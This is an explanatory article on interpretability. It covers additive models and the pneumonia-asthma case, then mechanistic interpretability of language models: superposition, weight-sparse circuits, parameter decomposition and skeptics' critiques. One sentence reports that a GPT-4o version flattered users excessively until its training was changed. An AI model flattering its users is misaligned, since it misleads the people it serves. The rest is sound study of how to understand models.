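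Each curve's height also has to be fixed, because raising the late-payment curve by 1 and lowering the debt curve by 1 would not change any prediction. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies these models to ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, describes the usual remedy of shifting each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. The average-borrower column in the table above uses the same baseline. On every curve, a value above zero then means more risk than average, and a value below zero means less.

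### Pairs of features

Separate curves cannot represent a case where the effect of one feature depends on another. The extreme case is the earlier example, in which borrowers default exactly when they have a mortgage or a car loan but not both. Neither loan on its own separates defaulters from repayers, so both curves are flat and the model predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone.

Readable models can be much less accurate on real data. One task in the 2012 comparison was to tell images of the letters A to M from images of N to Z. Logistic regression misclassified 27.5% of them and the best additive model 17.2%, while a random forest misclassified 6.2%.

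*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) therefore added terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each depending on two features. A person can still read such a term as a heat map, with one feature along each side and color showing the term's contribution. For the two loans, it would be a two-by-two grid with high risk in two opposite corners.

Only some pairs of features need a term, shown as a heat map. In the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, only x₂ and x₃ need one. Although x₁ and x₃ appear together inside the logarithm, it splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃, which separate curves can represent. To find the pairs that need a term, the program first fits all the single curves. Then, for each pair, it tries one cut on each feature, which makes four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error within each quadrant. The pairs that remove the most error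 go into the model.

This search can pick the wrong pair when features are correlated. If x₁ closely tracks x₃, x₁ and x₂ may seem to interact when the real interaction is between x₃ and x₂. Lou and colleagues expect the false interaction to fade once the program adds the real pair and refits the model, but anyone who reads the heat map before then would draw a false conclusion.

Many people now use these models under the name *explainable boosting machine*. Schwartz and colleagues cite credit-scoring tests in which one performed about as well as XGBoost, a leading method whose combined trees nobody can read.

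### The pneumonia model

The best-known use of a readable part of a model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients because of a rule that another program had found in the data: patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

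Lipton traced this pattern to more aggressive treatment, which usually meant going straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and they knew several ways to fix it. They worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody would find. They chose logistic regression, which had also given asthma a negative weight, because they could simply change that weight.

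In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. The model had a curve for each feature and heat maps for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

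| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.857 |

The differences are small, but on this task the readable model cost nothing in accuracy.

Its graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as in the 1990s. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training data, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. Caruana and colleagues also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the 1990s project had missed. They suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

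A doctor who redraws the asthma graph has to choose its new height from medical knowledge, because the data contain too little about patients with asthma who went without intensive care. The original graph attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors already believed. If a treatment effect had made some condition look somewhat more dangerous than it is, that condition's graph would have seemed reasonable and might have stayed in the model.

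The age curve shows how easily a reader can explain a shape after seeing it. Predicted risk is flat up to about 50, then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump reflects retirement, which may change how active people are and what insurance they have. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artifact. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops uncertainty intervals for curves like this one. These intervals can help a reader judge whether a jump is noise, but they can't show whether retirement caused it.

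### Inputs that people recognize

In the pneumonia data, 91% of the patients had a heart rate of zero. Hospital staff had entered 0 when they did not measure the heart rate or assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120. The model's curve appears to show that heart rate makes little difference in that range, but the model had no data there. Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. The zero lowered their predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Heart rate is a familiar measure, but a person still has to know how the hospital kept its records to read these two curves.

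Other inputs, such as columns named only A, B and C, have no plain meaning. Heavy processing can also make familiar features hard to interpret. Suppose an analyst replaces the loan features with mixtures, one of which is 0.7 × late payments + 0.2 × debt ratio − 0.1 × years of credit history. A weight of 1.4 on this mixture corresponds to nothing a borrower would recognize. A reader could multiply everything out and recover a weight for each original feature, but only because the mixture is linear. If the analyst instead passed the features through a neural network and fed its outputs into a logistic regression, the final formula would still be a short sum, but readers would need an explanation of how the network computed the inputs to that sum.

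People differ in which features they understand, so an engineer can't judge alone whether a feature is understandable. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) built a questionnaire to measure how well people understand features. They drafted statements from earlier research, revised them with six experts and two small groups of laypeople, and tested them on 89 other people. They then recruited 1,440 adults online. Each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as cholesterol, debt and a personality score, by marking their agreement with 28 statements on a five-point scale.

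Rossberg and colleagues used half of the participants to find out which answers went together and the other half to check the result. The final scale has 8 statements for numerical features and 9 for categorical ones. In both versions the statements form two groups, one about the feature itself ("I know what this feature measures") and one about whether it belongs in the prediction ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome"). On most measures of fit, this two-part structure matched the second half of the sample well, while a single score matched it badly. One measure for the numerical scale was slightly outside the usual limit, which they attributed to the structure of the data.

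For decomposability, the first group of statements matters more. The second includes whether it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome, so people could understand a feature perfectly and still give it a low score. One focus group participant mentioned postcodes in mortgage decisions as a feature people might want to object to. The scale records how well people think they understand a feature, and nobody tested whether they were right.

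In a follow-up paper, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scores to choose a model's inputs. They used two datasets, one for predicting whether customers leave a telephone company and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. For each, they trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. In the medical data, this replaced a liver enzyme and a kidney measurement with age and weight. The accuracy of the two forests, averaged over the two possible outcomes, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Using only five features lowered accuracy more. A forest with all 24 medical features reached about 83%, compared with about 75% for either five-feature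 forest.

Sixty people then compared written explanations based on the two kinds of forest. They preferred explanations with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and about 72% for the medical data. But when 59 other people rated the explanations one at a time, the scores did not differ significantly. People seem to notice the better wording mainly when they see both versions side by side. A random forest isn't decomposable even when its features are understandable, so the result concerns only the inputs.

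### When a part's meaning depends on the other parts

Every reading of a weight so far has assumed that the other features stay the same. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows how much that assumption matters. A linear model of house prices that includes both floor area and the number of rooms may give rooms a negative weight, even though houses with more rooms usually cost more. Among houses of the same size, more rooms means smaller rooms, which buyers may dislike. Retraining the model without floor area would probably make the weight on rooms positive.

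Lipton makes the same point about flu vaccination, which can be positively or negatively associated with flu depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. An invented population of 1,000 old and 1,000 young people shows how. Among the old, 80% are vaccinated, and the risk of flu is 10% with the vaccine and 20% without it. Among the young, 20% are vaccinated, and the risks are 1% and 2%.

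| Group | Vaccinated | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in each age group, but vaccinated people catch flu more often overall because most of them are old, and old people catch it far more easily.

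Now suppose an analyst fits a logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature. The odds of flu are 82 to 918 for vaccinated people and 56 to 944 for unvaccinated people, so the odds ratio is about 1.5 and the weight is +0.41. Adding age as a second feature changes the weight on vaccination to about −0.80, an odds ratio of 0.45. In both models, the vaccination input has a plain name, the calculation is a sum, and training has found the single best solution. The weight changes sign because the first model compares all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, while the second compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age.

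An insurer that wants to predict claims and knows only who is vaccinated should use the positive weight, but a clinic would do harm by using it to decide whether to offer the vaccine.

Adding more features doesn't necessarily bring the weights closer to the true effects. Suppose the clinic adds each person's antibody level after the vaccination season. The vaccine works by raising that level, so among people with the same level it may make little difference, and its weight could shrink toward zero. The clinic has to know already that age comes before vaccination and antibodies come after it, because the fitted model doesn't contain that information. Lipton hopes, more modestly, that readable models will suggest causes that scientists can then test by experiment.

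The same caution applies to a refused borrower who wants to improve. The weights show exactly how a change in the file would affect the score, but not how it would affect the risk of default. According to Lipton, borrowers can improve the debt ratio in their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which raises their scores without making them better able to repay.

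Correlated features can make even the description of the model hard to use. In the earlier example, the lender's files list late payments twice, and the model gives the two columns weights of 5 and −4.2. Someone who read only the second weight would conclude that late payments make a borrower safer. Each weight correctly describes how the formula responds when one column changes and the other doesn't, but in the lender's files the two columns always change together.

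This dependence also complicates repairs like the one to the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining with a feature added or removed would change the curves of the other features. If a hospital deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, the curves for chronic lung disease or wheezing could absorb part of the same misleading effect. Editing the asthma graph in the finished model avoids that, but the hospital would have to repeat the edit after every retraining.

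### A thousand readable parts

Each part of a large model may be as clear as the weight on late payments even when nobody can understand the whole. Lou and colleagues conceded in 2012 that even linear models become unintelligible once they have hundreds of terms. In *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar sets the limit much lower, doubting that anyone can really picture a linear model with five features. He observes that in practice people look at such a model one weight at a time.

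In the same study, Caruana and colleagues ran into the problem with their second model, which predicted whether hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days of going home. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and the model had 4,456 terms. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784. A doctor who spent one minute on each term's graph would need more than 74 hours to see them all, and would have to remember the first graphs while looking at the last.

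Caruana and colleagues took three patients and showed the six terms that raised each one's risk the most, rather than presenting the whole model. One patient had a 93% predicted probability of returning to the hospital. All six of that patient's terms were drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy, so a doctor would recognize the situation at once.

Together, the six terms add about 1.54 to the log-odds, which would raise the average patient's risk from about 9% to only 31%. Reaching 93% takes an increase of nearly 4.9, so about two thirds of the increase came from terms outside the top six. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, which is far fewer than 4,456 but still much more than a short list.

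For another patient, the top four terms were the numbers of hospital stays ever, in the past 12 months, in the past 6 months and in the past 3 months. A stay last week counts in all four, so a reader who treats them as four separate reasons will misunderstand the prediction. They make more sense as one reason, that this patient is often in the hospital. A person has to group the terms this way, which is a lot of work when there are thousands of overlapping features.

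Ranking the terms for one patient also doesn't help much with finding mistakes nobody had thought to look for, and the pneumonia model was valuable because it let experts do that. With 56 graphs, an expert could look at every one and notice that the model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk. With 4,456, a similar mistake could be in a graph that never ranks in the top six for any patient whose prediction a doctor checks. Such mistakes are even harder to find in neural networks, which can have billions of unnamed weights.

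## Finding readable parts inside neural networks

The pneumonia model had a graph for asthma because hospital staff had recorded asthma as a feature. The inside of a neural network has no such labels, so a person who wants to read it must first work out what its parts are, and then what each part means.

Most research on this problem concerns language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass it through a series of layers. A typical layer has *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *neurons*, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The numbers computed along the way, called *activations*, change with every token, while the weights stay the same.

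Researchers have tried to read neurons, attention heads and individual weights, the obvious parts to start with, and found that none of them reliably has a single meaning in ordinary networks.

### Superposition

One likely reason is *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues explored in small networks in 2022. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three kinds of text:

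| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can detect French by computing −0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2. The result is 1 for French and −0.5 for code or a recipe. If the network then sets negative results to zero, as many networks do, the detector gives 0 for code or a recipe. A recipe in French would produce the sum of two patterns, (−1, 0), and the detectors for French and for recipes would each give only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together.

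Neuron 1's activation doesn't distinguish French from a recipe, so a person couldn't give the neuron a sensible name by studying it in isolation. The weight of −0.5 in the French detector also means little without the 0.87 beside it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis more generally in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. On this view, an ordinary *dense* network, in which almost every weight is nonzero, approximates a much larger network with far fewer connections per neuron. The larger network would be easier to read, but nobody has its weights.

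### Decomposing the activations

Until recently, the most popular response was to look for the patterns in the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a list of patterns, usually many more than there are neurons, and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. In the example, it would ideally recover the patterns for code, French and recipes. A *transcoder* replaces a whole layer of neurons with a much wider one that learns to imitate the original layer's output while using only a few units at a time.

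Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, credit these methods with real advances but object that the parts they produce don't belong to the network. A transcoder has a different form from the layer it imitates, so a researcher who finds its unit for French still doesn't know which of the network's own weights to change, or whether the transcoder will keep matching the layer on new kinds of text. Similarly, a short scorecard fitted to the decisions of a lender's opaque model would be easy to read, but its points would not be part of the model.

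The patterns these methods find can also depend on how many the researcher chooses to look for. With a higher number, the methods tend to split a broad pattern, such as French, into narrower ones, such as French news and French recipes. In the extreme, a transcoder could memorize the data by giving every training text its own unit.

Some researchers question whether neurons need replacing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the patterns from sparse autoencoders. That would make neurons a reasonable place to start, though even when a task needs few neurons, some of them may have more than one meaning.

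### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle. After every training step, their program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix (a table of weights) and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, until about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so the network is less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

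The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of neurons and other small units that can do the task when every other unit is frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

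One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string of text. An early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

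Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. With two opening brackets among 10 tokens, for example, the average is 0.2, and with one it is 0.1. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. They were right, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This result supports their explanation better than the circuit's small size does, because they used the explanation to predict a mistake that the model's usual behavior would not have suggested.

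Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger network improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. In preliminary results, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model predicted.

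The circuits found this way may not show how the model actually works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense task, in which "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when" and the same sentence about Leo should continue with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units for a sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he". Since children's stories would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that did something else.

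In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori used only sentences with one male and one female name to search for circuits. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits got these sentences wrong almost every time, because they chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Someone who read such a circuit would learn a rule that the full model doesn't follow.

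Drori set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. Drori blames the search method and takes no position on sparse training.

### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit also covers only one task. Leo Gao, lead author on the sparse-model paper, concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

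Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much harder this is. They sampled nonzero weights from the neuron layers of four models and ran the same automatic test on each weight.

1. *Ablate the weight.* The program sets the weight to zero, runs the model on a large body of text, and records how much the predictions change at each token.
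2. *Describe when it matters.* A language model reads the passages where the predictions changed most and proposes up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions. A rule might be true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".
3. *Score each rule.* The program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule is true and measures the model's loss. It then does the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule is false.
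4. *Check the best rule on new text.* The program scores the winning rule again on ten samples of text that the language model never saw.

The scoring uses two quantities. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L₋ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L_f the loss with the weight kept only where the rule f is true, and L_not-f the loss with it kept only where f is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

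inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Keeping it only at "import" and "from" gives a loss of 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Keeping it everywhere else gives 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes at 0.75 or above.

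The program rejects any rule that is true at more than half of all tokens, because a rule that was always true would get a perfect score without explaining anything. For the strictest measure, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call the robust rate, a weight's average score on the ten new samples must reliably pass the threshold.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust rate |
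|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, about one weight in eight in Pythia seems to have a readable role, but almost none of those descriptions hold up on the new samples. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by as much as 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

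Some of the surviving descriptions are specific. One neuron in the sparse code model appears to detect numbers. Its nine incoming weights have separate roles, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Decomposability requires a meaning for every parameter, and robust descriptions of 15% of the nonzero weights fall far short of that. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a weight of zero is trivial to understand, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. If 99% of the weights are zero, then of every 10,000 weights, 9,900 are zero, 15 have a robust description and 85 do not. More than 99% of the parameters are then readable, but the model's behavior depends entirely on the 100 that aren't zero. The test may also miss some readable weights, because its rules use only nearby tokens and can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

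### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Single weights are the wrong parts to read in a dense network. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find better parts by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the second is x₁ + 3x₂, so the rows of the matrix are (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix is the sum of two others. One has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so it doubles the sum of the inputs and adds the result to both outputs. The other has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it adds x₁ − x₂ to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Each is a *rank-one* matrix, which means that it computes a single number from the inputs and writes it to the outputs in a single pattern.

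When both inputs are 1, their difference is zero, so the second component contributes nothing and can be deleted without changing the result. Deleting any of the four original weights, however, would change it.

The same matrix can be split in other ways, such as into one component for each input. That split is better if usually only one input is active at a time, while the split into sum and difference is better if the inputs are usually equal or opposite. A method therefore needs a way to choose between splits based on the data the network receives.

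Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, set four requirements for a good split:

- The components add up to the network's original weights.
- As few components as possible are necessary on any one input.
- The network still gives the same output when the unnecessary components are removed in any combination, or only partly removed.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

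For each matrix W, their method learns components that satisfy

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

V_c is the pattern that component c reads, U_c is the pattern it writes, and Δ is what is left over. Restricting the components to rank one keeps them fairly simple, and a penalty on components that are needed very often favors splitting them further. A second network estimates each component's importance g_c for each token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every component by a factor m_c between g_c and 1, so a component with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can take any factor from 0 to 1.

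In *adversarial parameter decomposition*, an adversary chooses these factors to disrupt the network's output as much as it can, and training looks for components that preserve the output anyway. Without an adversary, a decomposition could contain one component for each training text that reproduces the right output, with all the others counted as unnecessary. That would work if the others were always removed together, but leaving some of them partly in place would ruin the output. The adversary also exposes pairs of components that cancel out. If one component strongly raises the probability of the word "he" and another lowers it equally, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction, so both count as necessary.

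Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back, and got 9,972 components in use. The network needs about 205 of them per token on average. Many have a recognizable role. One is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another on the word "it". Giving the method room for up to four times as many components did not increase the number it used, so it doesn't seem to split patterns the way transcoders do.

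The results also suggest that attention heads are hard to read because one mechanism can be spread over several of them. Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. But the components responsible for attending to recent tokens spanned several heads, so studying that head alone would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Removing one of these components greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

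The decomposition is far from exact. The network's loss is almost unchanged with all the components in place, at 2.72 compared with 2.71, but it rises to about 2.94 with only those marked as necessary. The original network had reached that level after 12% of its training. The components marked as unnecessary can also do harm. When the adversary gets 20 steps to find a damaging combination of them, the predictions change noticeably, and after 320 steps they bear no resemblance to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition should resist such attacks better than this one does, but they don't expect it to resist them perfectly, because an unlimited adversary can build up a large effect from random noise.

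One of their examples supports Drori's worry about small circuits. The model correctly predicts that "< u , v" should end with a closing angle bracket. When the researchers deleted everything unnecessary at once, they could explain this prediction with only 14 components. When they let an adversary choose what to delete, the same 14 failed completely. A search that allowed for an adversary kept 162 components for a similar prediction earlier in the same text.

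### Editing by hand

If the components are real parts of the network, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a component that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its input pattern but replaced its output pattern with one that favors the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o", with limited effects on other text.

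Ordinary retraining can do the same job. The researchers trained small adjustments to the same matrix and compared the results with their manual edit. Retraining on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, while retraining on only 10 had fewer side effects on the surrounding text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they chose the task because the model had a few components that dealt only with emoticons. The edit shows that a person can sometimes use the meaning of a component to change a model, but not yet that this is the best way to do it.

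Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, use less computing power by decomposing only what the network uses for chosen inputs. A single catch-all component holds everything else. They searched the same four-layer model for the parts that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, and found 1,638 components. The search took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition. A model made of these components alone behaves much like the original on CSS but breaks down on English and other programming languages.

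Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a larger model with 12 layers. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd" to shorten the names of two popular tools, and the model had learned both phrases. The researchers found two pairs of components that seemed specific to these phrases and swapped what the components in each pair write. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed. The method had not been trained to make swaps possible, so their success is good evidence that these components do what the researchers thought. But short memorized phrases are easy to edit, and the researchers expect editing a model's knowledge of the world to be harder. A network may also have several mechanisms for one task, and a decomposition could find one and miss the others.

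### What a readable part tells a person

All these models are small. Vigouroux and Sharkey's largest is about the size of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a method that takes less computation. They approximate each matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, without training a substitute network. They tried this on a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters and on all the attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or adversarial decomposition. However, they mainly measured how small the circuits are, and Drori's nonsense task shows that a small circuit can still be misleading.

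Knowing when a part matters is also less than knowing what it does. In the loan model, a person might discover that the weight of 0.8 affects only applicants with late payments, without learning that each late payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their test shows only when a part matters. Bushnaq and colleagues get somewhat further, because they know exactly what each component reads and writes. But many components feed their outputs into the same neurons, whose curves combine them in ways more complicated than addition. The team's diagrams show how strongly one component influenced another on a particular text, but nobody could calculate the network's output from the diagrams alone.

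Such parts have no specified place in Lipton's scheme. Researchers find them after training, as they do post-hoc explanations, but a post-hoc explanation need not show how the model works. A parameter decomposition is tied more closely to the model because its components and the remainder add up to the model's weights. Infinitely many other splits add up to the same weights, so the stronger reason to count it as transparency is that removing or rewiring the components has the effects their descriptions predict. Names such as "emoticon component" are still post-hoc, because a person or a language model writes them after looking at examples, and they can be plausible but wrong.

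*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. If so, two careful decompositions of the same network ought to agree. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that across full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starts, the best-matching components had an average similarity of about 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). This is too high to be chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but far from agreement. Vigouroux and Sharkey's own targeted decompositions agreed more closely. Decomposition is itself a form of training, and nobody has proved that it leads to a unique solution.

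### Is the project misguided?

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms, and some researchers think it is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to fit in about a paragraph. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A short explanation will also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

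The argument about length is strong against simulatability, since nobody will ever work through a terabyte of weights. It is weaker against decomposability, which requires a meaning for each part, not a summary of the whole. A person could look up one component out of a billion when it mattered, as a doctor could look up one graph out of 4,456. But the point about rare cases also applies to parts. The 14 components that explained the angle bracket left out most of what the prediction depended on, and only a minority of the weights in the best sparse model are readable.

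Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers once found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used different sentences. A DeepMind team spent months on a circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters, and its explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach they say has already helped make models more honest and harder to attack.

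They wrote before the work on sparse training and adversarial decomposition described here, which answers part of their complaint. Testing descriptions on new text directly checks for the kind of mistake made with BERT, and the swapped abbreviations are a success that earlier work lacked. The complaint about size still holds, because a terabyte stores about 500 billion weights at two bytes each, more than 7,000 times as many as in the largest language model fully decomposed with an adversary in these studies.

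Defenders reply that the goal is worth the difficulty. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that other methods explain AI systems only piecemeal. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that people built these networks and can inspect them completely, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, which biologists study anyway. Potts also credits interpretability with improvements to the design of models, but concedes that it has no clear success in safety yet. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused the flattery.

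In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a partial shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress more directly. Leo Gao defends the ambitious approach, arguing that developers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future models. He also sees steady progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, while sparse models do tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen much smaller units. Yet he admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

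A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, even for one question at a time, because being certain of an answer would require examining the whole network to show that nothing elsewhere undermines it. The commenter gives the practical example of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one. An ablation can then make an important part seem to do nothing.

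## How the two forms relate, and how later writers redefined them

The loan model has both algorithmic transparency and decomposability, and a large neural network has neither in full. Other models have only one of the two.

### Four models

Training the loan model with an L2 penalty leads to a single best set of weights, and a person can state what each weight means.

Suppose the lender instead buys data from a broker that supplies 500 numbered columns for each applicant. Each column combines several measurements, and the broker won't disclose how. If the lender fits a logistic regression to these columns with the same penalty, the proof about training still holds, but the lender could not tell a refused applicant what column 212 measures.

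A small decision tree grown greedily is the opposite case. Anyone can read a tree that splits first on late payments and then on the debt ratio, but the greedy method may miss a better tree, and small changes in the files can change the tree a lot. Suppose that among 1,000 past borrowers, a first split on late payments misclassifies 180 and a first split on the debt ratio misclassifies 182. The program picks late payments, but replacing three files could reverse that choice, and then every later split might change too. In a penalized logistic regression, replacing three files would normally shift the weights only slightly.

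The greedy program always produces the same tree from the same files. This gives it a little algorithmic transparency, but less than a proof that training finds the best model would.

A large neural network has a little of each form of transparency, since developers can often predict its average loss and researchers can interpret some of its components.

### Trading one form for the other

Lipton argued in 2016 that choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability. A linear model only adds up its inputs, so it often needs heavily processed features to perform as well as a network. A network can start from raw measurements, which have familiar names.

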